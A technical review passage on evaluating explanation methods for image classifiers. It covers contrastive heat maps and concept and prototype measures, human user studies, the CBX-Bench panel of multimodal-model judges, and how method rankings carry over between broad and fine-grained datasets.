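Finer-CAM makes heat maps that contrast a class with similar classes. An ordinary class activation map sums the feature map's channels, each multiplied by its importance for the class. In Grad-CAM, a common version, these multipliers at the last layer are proportional to the class weights $w_c$. Finer-CAM instead uses $w_c - 0.6\,w_d$, where $d$ is a similar class, and averages over the three most similar classes. This reduces the emphasis on the grosbeak's blue body and brings out its wings.

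To test the maps, Zhang, Gu and colleagues masked the top 5% of pixels and measured the relative drop, the fall in the target class's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's probability. Finer-CAM raised Grad-CAM's relative drop from 0.101 to 0.112 on CUB and from 0.055 to 0.060 on Stanford Cars. The ordinary deletion score, which uses only the target class's probability, did not distinguish the two methods, since it was 0.024 for both on both datasets.

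On a dataset of 525 bird species, using the classifier's second choice as the foil raised the relative drop from 0.174 to 0.198, but using its fourth left it unchanged. The second choice has an advantage on this measure because the relative drop also compares the target with a similar class. Finer-CAM helps little if the classifier is wrong or if no other class resembles the target. *CASE* (2025), a related heat-map method, takes its foils from the classes that the classifier most often confuses with the target on validation images.

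*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts heat maps by the question they are used to answer. A question can concern a class ("why husky?") or a group ("why dog?"), and it can stand alone or name an alternative ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The paper proposes four measures, all based on masking the highlighted pixels in steps. The table gives the ImageNet scores, using a ResNet-50, for Grad-CAM and IIA, a method that combines evidence from several layers. Higher scores are better.

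| Question | What the measure follows | IIA | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a sports car and not a convertible? | the foil's lead over the explained class | 25.07 | 22.64 |
| Why a sports car and not another car? | the class's fall and the other cars' rise | 5.38 | 4.52 |
| Why a car? | the average fall across the group | 46.17 | 42.58 |
| Why a car and not a truck? | one group's fall and the other's rise | 36.4 | 32.5 |

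Elisha and colleagues conclude that groups are easier to explain than single classes, but the formulas differ too much for the scores to establish this. The scale of the group measure is also unclear. Each group has at least five classes, whose probabilities add up to at most 1, so the average fall in probability can't exceed 0.2, or 20%. The reported 46.17 therefore can't be a percentage calculated with the published formula.

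Comparisons within a row are safer. The five methods tested on this network rank in the same order on all four measures, so moving from groups to single classes didn't change which heat map was best. On CDROP, an older contrastive measure, IIA ranks third instead of first. For these heat maps, the choice of contrastive measure affected the ranking more than the move from groups to single classes did.

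### What the predicted class's score leaves out

Many deletion tests track only the model's output for the predicted class. For the husky image, one explanation ranks the coat first and another ranks the blue eyes first. The table shows the results of removing each concept. The last column adds 100 unrelated classes, each with a score of 0.

| Removed | Husky score | Lead over malamute | Husky probability, two breeds only | Husky probability, 100 classes added |
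|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 2 | 88% | 88% |
| Thick coat | 3 | 2 | 88% | 16% |
| Blue eyes | 9 | −1 | 27% | 27% |

If a test measures the husky score, the explanation that ranks the coat first does better, because removing the coat lowers that score by 8 points and removing the eyes lowers it by only 2. But the coat identifies the kind of dog, not the breed, so removing it doesn't change the margin by which the husky outscores the similar breed.

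Probabilities take the other classes into account, so the result depends on which classes the task includes. With only the two breeds, the explanation that ranks the eyes first does clearly better. Once the unrelated classes are added, the one that ranks the coat first does better, although the image and the weights of both breeds are the same. A method that tends to rank group features first could therefore beat one that ranks breed features first on a broad task and lose to it on a fine-grained one, without either explanation changing. Tracking the margin over a fixed foil avoids this, because the margin doesn't depend on the remaining classes.

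### A contrastive measure for concept methods

To compare concept methods this way, researchers would choose one foil per image and use it for every method. Elisha and colleagues use the highest-scoring alternative from the same group. Each method would then rank its concepts by their effect on the margin. Researchers would remove the top few from the features, record how far the margin moves in the predicted direction, and subtract the movement from removing the same number of random concepts. Also reporting the specificity score, with the same random baseline, would show whether the concepts identify the species or only the group.

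How to calculate a concept's effect on the margin depends on the method. In a concept bottleneck model with a linear final layer, it is the concept score times the difference between the two class weights. For ICE or a sparse autoencoder, the formula for contrastive concept importance applies. TCAV can use the slope of the margin:

$$\big(\nabla s_a - \nabla s_b\big)\cdot v_j$$

A positive slope means that a step towards the concept raises the target's score relative to the foil's, even if both scores rise. CoProNN, which does not use the final layer, has no direct equivalent. SURF could also report the error in the difference between two class scores.

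Existing concept-based contrastive methods are evaluated on other properties, such as the length and stability of the explanation. To contrast a teapot with a vase, *Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* finds the most similar image of the other class, discards every concept that both images contain and lists the rest. It then measures how long the list is and how much it changes when the image is altered slightly. The median length was about 17 concepts for the most relevant quarter of the evidence and about 100 for the least relevant. A short, stable list may still have little effect on the margin between the two classes. Discarding shared concepts also hides differences of degree. If both objects have a handle but the classifier gives it more weight for teapots, the list leaves the handle out.

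Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal changes the prediction to any other class. In the husky example, the only such set is the blue eyes. This method finds the decisive concept without needing a foil, but the user can't choose which class to compare against. To save computation, they assume that restoring a removed concept never changes the prediction from the original class to another. Their experiments support this for everyday objects and satellite images. The assumption may fail more often for similar classes, since restoring a concept like the curled tail can change a narrow decision from husky to malamute.

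### A contrastive measure for prototype methods

In a part-prototype network, prototype $j$ contributes $(w_{aj} - w_{bj})\,g_j$ to the margin, where $g_j$ is its highest similarity in the image and $w_{aj}$ and $w_{bj}$ are its weights for the target and foil classes. ProtoPNet initializes each prototype's weight to 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class, so $w_{aj} - w_{bj}$ starts at 1.5 for the target's prototypes, −1.5 for the foil's and 0 for all others.

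Suppose the head and wing prototypes of species A have similarities of 4.6 and 2.4, and those of species B have 0.7 and 2.3. The margin is

$$1.5\,(4.6 - 0.7) + 1.5\,(2.4 - 2.3) = 5.85 + 0.15 = 6.0$$

ProtoPNet's usual explanation would show species A's wing prototype as evidence for A, but species B's wing prototype matches almost as well and cancels nearly all of that evidence when the two species are compared. A contrastive explanation therefore has to show the prototypes of the foil, B, as well. In PIP-Net, classes share prototypes, so a wing prototype with equal weights for both species cancels out of the comparison.

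Researchers could then mask the image regions that match the highest-ranked prototypes and again compare the change in the margin with the change from masking random regions. They could also use FunnyBirds to check explanations against known answers. If two of its artificial species differ only in their tails, a correct contrastive explanation should include only the tail.

The measures that Schlinge and colleagues group under "contrastivity" include the distance between prototypes in feature space, the distance between the places where prototypes match, and how selectively a prototype responds across the test images. None of them uses the difference between two class scores, so a set of prototypes can do well on all of them without showing why the classifier chose one species over another.

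A network can also learn separate prototypes for groups of species and for individual species. *What Do You See in Common?* (Manogaran, Maruf and colleagues, 2024) trained HComP-Net on 190 CUB species arranged in an evolutionary tree. At each fork, every branch has its own prototypes. Training favours prototypes that appear in all species on their branch and penalises those that appear on the other branches. Otherwise, a prototype for the lion's mane and another for the bobcat's spots could together identify the cat family without showing anything that cats have in common.

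For the western grebe, the prototypes focused first on the neck, at the fork that separates grebes from birds such as albatrosses, then on the eye region, and finally on the bill, which separates it from the horned grebe. The explanation therefore gives evidence for the group and for the species at different levels. This reduces accuracy, which was 70.0% compared with 83.4% for PIP-Net.

Manogaran and colleagues report a part purity of 0.77, compared with 0.14 for HPnet, an earlier hierarchical network. Their purity measure is strict because it requires a prototype to match the same part in every species on its branch, but it doesn't test whether the model uses that part to choose between branches. Masking the part and measuring the change in the margin between two branches would test this.

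## Judgements by people and by multimodal models

An explanation can identify the part that distinguishes two species and still not help the person reading it, so researchers also test explanations on people. Some now use multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, to judge explanations at lower cost.

### What researchers ask people

The simplest studies collect people's opinions of the explanations. For *DisParQ* (2026), 120 participants rated from 1 to 5 how consistently a prototype's image patches showed the same thing, and they rated DisParQ's prototypes above PIP-Net's. For *ProDG* (2026), people judged how closely generated prototypes resembled the image, using three examples from ImageNet and three from CUB. Researchers can collect such opinions on any dataset, but people may like an explanation that doesn't help them.

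Other studies test whether people understand the classifier. Participants see some of its predictions with explanations and then predict its answers for new images. A participant's prediction is correct if it matches the classifier's answer, even when the classifier is wrong.

A different test is whether explanations improve people's own decisions. Participants either name the class themselves or decide whether the classifier's label is correct. The results depend most on granularity, because people also use their own knowledge. Anyone can reject the label "zebra" on a photograph of a turtle without an explanation. Most people cannot tell that the label "*A. bicolor*" is wrong on a photograph of *Andrena fulva*, so they have to rely on the explanation. It can therefore help them more, but it can also mislead them more easily.

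### Accepting or rejecting a label

Two studies, from 2021 and 2022, tested such decisions on both kinds of task. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a ResNet-34 had correctly labelled images from ImageNet or Stanford Dogs. Everyone saw the classifier's confidence and three typical photographs of the predicted class. Most groups also saw an explanation, which was either a heat map or the three training images of the predicted class nearest to the new image in feature space. One type of heat map marked the most noticeable object without using the classifier. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

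| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM heat map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation heat map | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The nearest images ranked first on ImageNet but fourth of five on dogs, where they did significantly worse than no explanation. Grad-CAM did about as well as the heat map that didn't depend on the classifier, so people probably learned little more from it than where the object was.

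The change of rank depends on an unusual mix of images. A third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had made tiny changes to the pixels to fool the classifier. The classifier had mislabelled another third without such changes. Someone who rejected every label would therefore have scored about 67%, more than any group scored on dogs. On unaltered dog photographs, weighted by how often each kind of case occurs in practice, the nearest images were the best explanation, at 82.9%, and they were also the best on adversarial ImageNet images. They failed only on adversarial images of similar classes, because they then often showed a breed almost identical to the true one.

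*Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen, 2022) tested explanations that show matching image parts. Its classifiers, EMD-Corr and CHM-Corr, compare a new image with training images using five pairs of small patches. The explanation shows up to five training images of the predicted class, with boxes around the matching patches. It resembles a part-prototype explanation, except that the parts come directly from the training images instead of a learned set. The study had 709 participants, about 60 for each combination of method and dataset, and half of the labels they judged were wrong.

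| Classifier and explanation | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no explanation | 81.6% | 65.5% |
| Nearest neighbours, whole images | 75.8% | 64.8% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.7% | 64.1% |
| EMD-Corr, boxes shown | 78.9% | 67.6% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes hidden | 77.6% | 65.7% |
| CHM-Corr, boxes shown | 77.2% | 69.7% |

People without an explanation did best on ImageNet but came fourth on the bird dataset, CUB. This comparison is weak because the classifiers made different mistakes and each group judged different images. Comparing the same classifier with and without boxes is more informative. The boxes made no significant difference on ImageNet, but on CUB they significantly raised accuracy, by 3.5 points for EMD-Corr and 4.0 points for CHM-Corr. This is good evidence that pointing to parts helps lay people more on a fine-grained task, although the two tasks also differed in image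 domain and features.

The advantage on birds also depends on how often the classifier is wrong. With CHM-Corr's boxes, people rejected 53.5% of the wrong labels, compared with 41.2% for people without an explanation. But they accepted only 86.0% of the correct labels, compared with 89.9%. If the classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of the images, the two groups make equally many correct decisions when

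$$0.860\,(1-e) + 0.535\,e = 0.899\,(1-e) + 0.412\,e$$

This gives $e \approx 0.24$. The study set the share of wrong labels at 50%, but the ResNet-50 mislabels only about 14% of CUB's test images. At that rate, people without an explanation would decide correctly slightly more often than people with one. The team results fit this calculation. When the classifier decided the images on which it was confident and people decided the rest, accuracy on CUB was 87.5% with the unexplained ResNet-50 and 86.3% with CHM-Corr. Someone who mainly wants to catch errors may still prefer the boxes.

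Letting people choose the parts themselves may not help. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), users could tell CHM-Corr which regions of a bird to compare. For one image of a chipping sparrow, changing the regions changed the label from Baird's sparrow to three other sparrows in turn, all incorrect.

### Hiding the class names

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) left out the class names so that participants' knowledge would matter less. They ran 19 studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the other, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the one they thought was correct, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The table gives the four-way results only for images that the classifier had labelled correctly.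 BagNet here produces heat maps that add up the evidence from small patches.

| Method and dataset | Correct class picked from four | Correct predictions accepted | Wrong predictions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, CUB | 71.2% | 72.4% | 32.8% |
| BagNet, CUB | 45.6% | 75.6% | 42.4% |
| ProtoPNet, CUB | 54.5% | 73.2% | 46.4% |
| ProtoTree, CUB | 33.8% | 66.0% | 37.2% |
| Grad-CAM, ImageNet | 51.2% | 70.8% | 44.8% |
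| BagNet, ImageNet | 38.4% | 66.0% | 35.6% |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. In the four-way task, Grad-CAM beat BagNet on both datasets. When people judged single predictions, BagNet did better on birds and Grad-CAM did better on ImageNet. This reversal may be due to chance, because the differences in how often people rejected wrong predictions are less than two standard errors on both datasets. Without class names, birds were no harder than everyday objects, and people picked the correct class from Grad-CAM's heat maps more often on the bird dataset, CUB, than on ImageNet. ImageNet photographs often contain several objects, which may make it unclear what a heat map should highlight.

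HIVE tested only the two heat-map methods on both datasets, so its results cannot show whether prototype methods rank the same on both. On CUB, people's ratings of how well an image part matched a prototype had no significant relation to ProtoPNet's similarity scores, and almost none to ProtoTree's (correlation 0.06). An image part that the network scores as similar to a prototype may therefore not look similar to a person. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hides the similarity scores and groups the prototypes by class, which is not how many of these networks reach a decision. It also argues that fine-grained ratings of vague qualities are unreliable.

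Kim, Meister and colleagues also asked participants how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they chose it over one with them. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses such as driving. Participants were thus willing to give up this much accuracy for explanations that often failed to show them when the model was wrong.

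### Learning to predict the classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested 1,150 participants' understanding of image classifiers. In each of three sessions, a participant studied five images with the classifier's labels and explanations, then predicted the classifier's labels for seven new images without explanations. A heat map shown during the test could have given away the label. A method's utility is people's accuracy after training with its explanations divided by accuracy after training without any, so a utility above 1 means that the explanations helped.

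Fel and colleagues later ran the same test on the concepts found by ACE and CRAFT. The table includes two of the six heat-map methods and, as a control, a heat map that does not depend on the classifier.

| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control heat map | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
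| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

All three tasks were about telling two similar classes apart, so the study does not compare broad and fine-grained tasks. This includes the fox task, which may sound broad because both papers call it "ImageNet". The study does show that a classifier can use different evidence for similar classes. The husky and wolf classifier had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. Once an explanation showed this, people could predict the classifier's output well, although the animals look alike. After the last session, 95.5% of predictions were right with CRAFT and 62.9% without explanations.

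Colin and colleagues measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. The more alike the regions were, the less the heat maps helped. Their explanation is that knowing where the classifier looks, for example at the ears, does not help if both classes are foxes with ears and the difference is in the shape of the ears.

On this account, concepts should help most where heat maps fail, since they are meant to show what the classifier detects. The results only partly support this: CRAFT was far better than any heat map for huskies and wolves, but barely better than the best one for leaves, and it did not help with foxes. People could still recognise CRAFT's concepts. In a separate test on ImageNet classes, non-experts found the odd one out among five image crops 61% of the time, and 67% of the time when CRAFT had split the concept into finer ones. Recognising a concept is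 evidently easier than predicting what a classifier will do with it. The classifier's mistakes alone cannot explain why explanations failed with foxes, because half of its labels were wrong both in that task and in the husky and wolf task, where explanations helped.

Automatic scores did not predict how useful the heat maps were. Colin and colleagues found no positive relation between utility and deletion scores, and Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen found at most a weak relation between people's accuracy and how well heat maps located the object. A method that ranks first in a deletion test may therefore not help people most.

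### The bee study

Chiaburu and colleagues tested CoProNN against lists of true concepts and in a study with people. Participants classified ten photographs of wild bees while seeing the classifier's suggestion. One group also saw which concepts CoProNN had found present or absent.

| Group | People | Correct answers out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation | 34 | 8.24 ± 1.28 |
| Suggestion only | 41 | 8.05 ± 1.64 |

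Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the explanations improved performance, but the difference is well within chance. Dividing it by its standard error gives

$$t = \frac{8.24 - 8.05}{\sqrt{1.28^2/34 + 1.64^2/41}} = \frac{0.19}{0.34} \approx 0.6$$

and a value of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. If the true difference were 0.19, a study would need roughly 960 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

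The classifier was right on eight of each participant's ten images, so always accepting its suggestion would have scored 8. Both groups did only slightly better. Participants with explanations accepted 23.5% of the wrong suggestions and those without accepted 29.3%, a difference that could also be due to chance. The study excluded people with fewer than four correct answers, which left 75 of the original 80.

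In a survey, 62% of the participants who had seen explanations agreed that these helped them understand causes. This does not show that the explanations helped them classify bees better. Chiaburu and colleagues ran no user study on the five animals, so it is unknown how useful CoProNN is to people on a broad task.

More recently, Bogani (2026) reported two studies in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, with 705 participants in total and two classes in each task. In these studies, concept bottleneck models could make people more accurate than they were alone or with an unexplained model, but only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people actively changed concepts to see the effect. Fine-grained tasks will usually seem difficult to lay people, but their concepts are often hard to identify. For example, a "smooth shiny dark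 brown" abdomen is harder to make out in a photograph than a zebra's stripes. Concept explanations could therefore be either more or less useful on fine-grained tasks than on broad ones.

### CBX-Bench

In CBX-Bench, published in August 2026, Karadag and colleagues asked people and multimodal models which explanation they preferred. The human study compared three concept bottleneck models: LF-CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite, the model from *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*. The researchers took 100 images from each of CUB, ImageNet-100 and Places365, each from a different class. They drew random samples until they found one on which each model's accuracy was within two percentage points of its accuracy on the full test set.

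Annotators, mostly students, saw an image, its true class, two models' predictions and, for each prediction, up to five concepts with their contributions. They chose the more useful explanation or marked the two as equally good or equally bad. Pairing three models gave three comparisons per image and 900 in total. Three people judged each comparison, giving 2,700 judgements.

The annotators often disagreed. After merging the two kinds of tie, all three gave the same answer in 283 comparisons (31.4%), two of three agreed in 508, and all three differed in 109. If they had chosen at random between the two explanations and a tie, 11% of the comparisons would be unanimous, so they share some judgement of what makes a good explanation.

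Karadag and colleagues then built a panel of five small multimodal models from the InternVL, Qwen and Gemma families. Each model sees one explanation at a time and rates it from 1 to 9. The quality score of an explanation is the sum of the five ratings, rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$q = \frac{\text{sum of the five ratings} - 5}{40}$$

Ratings of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33 and give a score of 0.70. A method's score on a dataset is the average over its 100 images.

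Showing the models two explanations side by side, as the annotators saw them, worked less well. Swapping their order changed a model's preference in 17% to 33% of comparisons. Rating explanations separately avoids this problem, and new methods can be added to the benchmark without repeating every comparison.

### How well the panel matches people

Karadag and colleagues checked the panel by turning its scores into preferences and counting how many matched the annotators'. For example, if people rank the three explanations of an image A, B, C and the panel ranks them A, C, B, the panel matches them on two of the three pairs. On images where people had a clear preference in every pair, the panel matched 70.7% of preferences, where chance is 50%. The rate was 68.5% on CUB, 68.8% on ImageNet-100 and 75.3% on Places365.

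The reported percentages imply that these results come from only 99 of the 300 images. That is enough to rule out chance, because the standard error is at most about 4.6 points, but not enough to show that the panel is worse on birds than on scenes. The match rose to 83.3% where the annotators were unanimous, but this figure seems to come from 12 images or fewer.

The best single model, Qwen3.5-9B, matched 63.3% of the clear preferences. The panel's lead comes partly from how ties are counted. A single model often gives two explanations the same whole-number rating, which counts as wrong when people had a preference. The panel rarely produces ties because it sums five ratings. When the test included comparisons that people had judged as ties, the panel matched 56.9% and Qwen3.5-9B matched 57.5%, with chance at 34.9%.

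Karadag and colleagues also used the same human judgements to choose the rating scale and the method of adding ratings, which makes the 70.7% optimistic. The effect is probably small, since panels using either of two shorter scales reached 67.3%.

### The scores

For the benchmark, the panel also rated two models that were not in the human study. CaBM captions the image, classifies the caption and derives its concepts from it. V2C-CBM is another recent bottleneck model. Neither has scores for Places365. In the table, quality is the panel's average score, and accuracy is measured on the full test set.

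| Model | CUB quality | CUB accuracy | ImageNet-100 quality | ImageNet-100 accuracy | Places365 quality | Places365 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.709 | 76.9% | 0.737 | 75.1% | – | – |
| VLG-CBM | 0.590 | 75.8% | 0.553 | 73.2% | 0.582 | 41.9% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.491 | 86.7% | 0.550 | 81.6% | 0.605 | 54.6% |
| LF-CBM | 0.486 | 74.3% | 0.500 | 72.0% | 0.596 | 43.7% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.309 | 83.0% | 0.371 | 84.1% | – | – |

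A model's accuracy predicts these scores poorly. V2C-CBM is the most accurate model on ImageNet-100 but has the lowest quality score. CBM-Suite is the most accurate on CUB, but its explanations score far below CaBM's.

Some of the differences are too small to support a ranking. On Places365, the highest and lowest scores differ by 0.023, which is less than one point in the sum of five ratings. VLG-CBM's lead over CBM-Suite on ImageNet-100 is even smaller.

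CaBM's first place still needs to be checked by people, because the annotators never saw its explanations. The human study therefore cannot show whether the panel rates them as people would. Language models might favour concepts that come from fluent captions. Three of CBX-Bench's five authors also wrote the CaBM paper, which is another reason for an independent comparison.

### Why a preferred explanation may not be faithful

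The annotators and the panel see only the image, the classes and the listed concepts. Suppose two models both report "black wing" with the same contribution, but one computes the score from the wing and the other from the head, as Saralajew and colleagues found in a model trained on CUB. The two explanations look identical, so the judges cannot tell which one is faithful.

People can even prefer the less faithful explanation. A faithful explanation of the husky and wolf classifier would list "snow", but most people would probably prefer one that listed "pointed ears", because that is a better reason to call an animal a wolf. That explanation would hide the classifier's fault. The panel's instructions have the same weakness, because the criterion under "Concept Faithfulness" is whether the weights reflect plausible importance, which a model can judge without knowing anything about the classifier.

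The display in CBX-Bench also doesn't show how complete an explanation is. Karadag and colleagues rescaled the contributions of the top five concepts to add up to 1, whether these concepts supplied most of the class score or only a little of it. Srivastava and colleagues found that LF-CBM often relies on many more than five concepts.

Asking people directly about faithfulness does not solve the problem. In the questionnaire for *Concepts from Representations* (2026), volunteers judge whether there is a clear causal relationship between the explanation and the prediction. One example explains the label "foxglove" partly by "used in medicinal teas and tinctures". Volunteers can tell that no photograph shows this, but not whether the concept affected the classifier. Karadag and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings do not prove that the top explanation is fully faithful.

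### What students can judge about birds

Students can check many bird concepts by looking at the image, as people did with the swapped attributes in the SUB benchmark. An annotator in CBX-Bench can therefore notice when an explanation lists a white throat for a bird with a black throat.

Judging whether a concept separates one species from its close relatives requires more knowledge. "Brown wings" may describe the sparrow in the photograph and also most other sparrows. A student who doesn't know the other species could easily prefer it to a more distinctive but less familiar marking. The annotators saw the name of the true species, which helps only if they know the bird.

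Judging from the reported percentages, the students had clear preferences in all three pairs for 36 of the 100 CUB bird images, compared with 32 for ImageNet-100 and 31 for Places365. They may have judged mainly whether the concepts were visible and well worded, which requires no knowledge of birds. The top rating on the panel's scale describes an explanation that a domain expert would find convincing, but no bird experts took part in the human study. Asking ornithologists to judge the same 300 bird comparisons would show whether experts prefer the same explanations.

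### Models that classify and explain at once

Multimodal models can also classify images and explain their own answers. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) gave four such models one or five labelled examples for each of two to four classes and asked them to classify a new image. Accuracy was 93.8% when the models gave only a label. It fell steadily as the required explanation became more formal, to 90.1% when they had to justify the label in description logic, a formal language for defining classes.

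Most of the drop came from one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average of the other three fell only from 93.3% to 92.5%. The overall drop was similar for pet breeds (4.1 points), flowers (3.5) and the everyday objects in CIFAR-10 (3.8). However, each question had so few classes that even the pet task could be as easy as telling a cat from a dog.

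## Whether rankings carry over from broad to fine-grained tasks

Few studies have run the same explanation methods on both a broad and a fine-grained task. These studies use different measures, so pooling their scores would be meaningless. But each study ranks its methods separately on each task, so we can check how closely its two rankings agree.

### Measuring agreement between two rankings

Kendall's tau compares two rankings one pair of methods at a time. With $n$ methods, of which $C$ pairs have the same order in both rankings and $D$ pairs have opposite orders,

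$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give values around 0.

By the average cosine scores of Chiaburu and colleagues, IBD ranks first, CoProNN second and TCAV third on the five animals. On the five bees, CoProNN and IBD swap places and TCAV stays third. The other two pairs keep their order, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. Tau is positive even though the best method changed, because it gives every pair the same weight. Someone who only wants to know which method to use should also compare which one ranks first on each task.

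Spearman's rank correlation, the other common coefficient, uses the squared differences between ranks. It is 0.5 for the animals and bees, so values of the two coefficients are not interchangeable. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses both and describes tau as more sensitive to local changes in order.

Comparing only a few methods provides little evidence about whether rankings carry over. With three methods, there are only six possible orders, so a random second ranking would give a tau of 1 in one case out of six and at least 1/3 in half of all cases. Even perfect agreement could easily be luck. With five methods, there are 120 possible orders, and a perfect match would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

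### The rankings side by side

*A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that rebuild CLIP's image vectors from the vectors of concept names. SpLiCE solves this problem separately for each image, and EXPLAIN-R uses a captioning model to find the concepts. GRACE, the paper's own method, learns one mapping for all images and is designed to preserve how similar the images are to one another. The paper measures faithfulness by how well the rebuilt vectors reproduce the predictions made from the original ones. The methods ranked the same on ImageNet and on the fine-grained Oxford Flowers dataset. GRACE scored 60.2 on ImageNet, SpLiCE 51.3 and EXPLAIN-R 50.2. On Oxford Flowers, GRACE scored 41.8, SpLiCE 26.1 and EXPLAIN-R 16.6.

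The table also includes the earlier comparisons that ranked at least three methods on both broad and fine-grained tasks. The tau values are calculated from the published scores.

| What the study ranked | Methods | Broad task | Fine-grained task | Tau | Same method first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match with true concepts (Chiaburu and colleagues) | 3 | five animals | five bees | 0.33 | no |
| Faithfulness of factorised features (Zhang and colleagues, ICE) | 3 | ImageNet | CUB | 1 | yes |
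| Faithfulness of text concepts (Peirone and colleagues) | 3 | ImageNet | Oxford Flowers | 1 | yes |
| Accuracy with five concepts per class, CLIP backbone (Srivastava and colleagues) | 5 | ImageNet | CUB | 0.8 | yes |
| Ratings by multimodal models (Karadag and colleagues) | 5 | ImageNet-100 | CUB | 1 | yes |
| Ratings by multimodal models (Karadag and colleagues) | 3 | Places365 | CUB | −0.33 | no |
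| Correct decisions by people (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen) | 5 | ImageNet | Stanford Dogs | −0.7 | no |

The rankings on broad and fine-grained tasks agree in some studies and disagree in others. Agreement is lowest in the study in which people accepted or rejected a classifier's label, more because of that study's unusual mix of images than because the task involved dogs.

The perfect agreement between the ImageNet-100 and CUB rankings depends on small score gaps, and Karadag and colleagues give no error bars. Each score averages 500 ratings (five models each judging 100 images). On CUB, LF-CBM would tie with CBM-Suite if one judge rated it one point higher on 20 of the 100 images. On ImageNet-100, a one-point change by one judge on about 13 images would close the gap between VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite. If both pairs swapped places, tau would be 0.6, and random rankings score at least that high 12%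 of the time.

Whether a gap between two models could be chance depends on how much the difference in their scores varies from image to image, which is unpublished. If the standard deviation of that difference were 0.2 on the scale from 0 to 1, the average over 100 images would have a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02, and gaps below about 0.04 could easily be chance. All the gaps on Places365 are smaller than that. On the other two datasets, CaBM ranks first and V2C-CBM last, each by more than 0.11, so under this assumption chance is unlikely to explain their places. But the human study included neither model.

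The rankings on Places365 and ImageNet-100 also have a tau of −0.33, although both datasets are broad. If the reversal is real, it is between scenes and objects rather than between broad and fine-grained tasks.

Methods can rank differently by accuracy on broad and fine-grained tasks even when their ranking by faithfulness stays the same. In the study by Peirone and colleagues, EXPLAIN-R was more accurate than GRACE on ImageNet (50.8% against 48.0%) but much less accurate on flowers (15.5% against 32.1%). Both were trained on ImageNet but not on flowers, so the reversal may mean only that GRACE generalizes better to unfamiliar images.

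### How much rankings vary at the same granularity

A low tau between the rankings on a broad task and a fine-grained one suggests an effect of granularity only if rankings on two tasks of the same kind agree more closely. *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 datasets for machine learning on tables, shows how to check this. It splits its datasets into non-overlapping sets, ranks the methods on each set and computes tau between the rankings. This measures how much a ranking depends on which datasets of the same kind were chosen.

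Research on image explanations has far fewer datasets, but *OPAL* lists the accuracy of nine part-prototype networks on five fine-grained ones. Tau between CUB and each of the other four is 0.39 for Stanford Cars, 0.33 for Stanford Dogs, 0.22 for Oxford Flowers, and 0.17 for Oxford-IIIT Pet (37 breeds of cats and dogs). The average over all ten pairs is 0.32, about the same as the 0.33 between the animals and the bees.

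These values are based on accuracy, not explanation quality, and some of the disagreement may come from mixed backbones. *OPAL* presents its table as a comparison on ConvNeXt-Tiny, but Janusz and colleagues list the same figure for ProtoPool on CUB, 85.5%, under ResNet-50. Still, the values vary so widely that a single tau of 1/3 is weak evidence about granularity. Domain also seems to matter, since the highest tau, 0.72, is between the two datasets that contain dog breeds, and the lowest, 0.06, is between cars and flowers.

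Rankings of heat-map methods are no more stable. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces a comparison of six methods that use heat maps to locate objects, all tuned in the same way. Of the 15 pairs of methods, seven keep the same order on ImageNet and CUB, six reverse, and two are tied on one of the datasets, so Kendall's tau is 0.07. The six methods' averages on ImageNet range only from 61.2 to 62.6, while a single method, ADL, scored between 58.4 and 66.3 on CUB depending on the backbone. With gaps this small, rankings would be unstable even if granularity had no effect.

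Changing the concept images or the classifier can also reorder methods on the same task. Chiaburu and colleagues tried three sets of concept images for the five animals. Tau between the ranking with detailed prompts and each of the other two rankings is −1/3, lower than between animals and bees. In Kumar and Ahuja's faithfulness test on Caltech-101, tau between the rankings of the sparse autoencoder, MCD and ICE on InceptionV3 and on VGG11 is 1/3.

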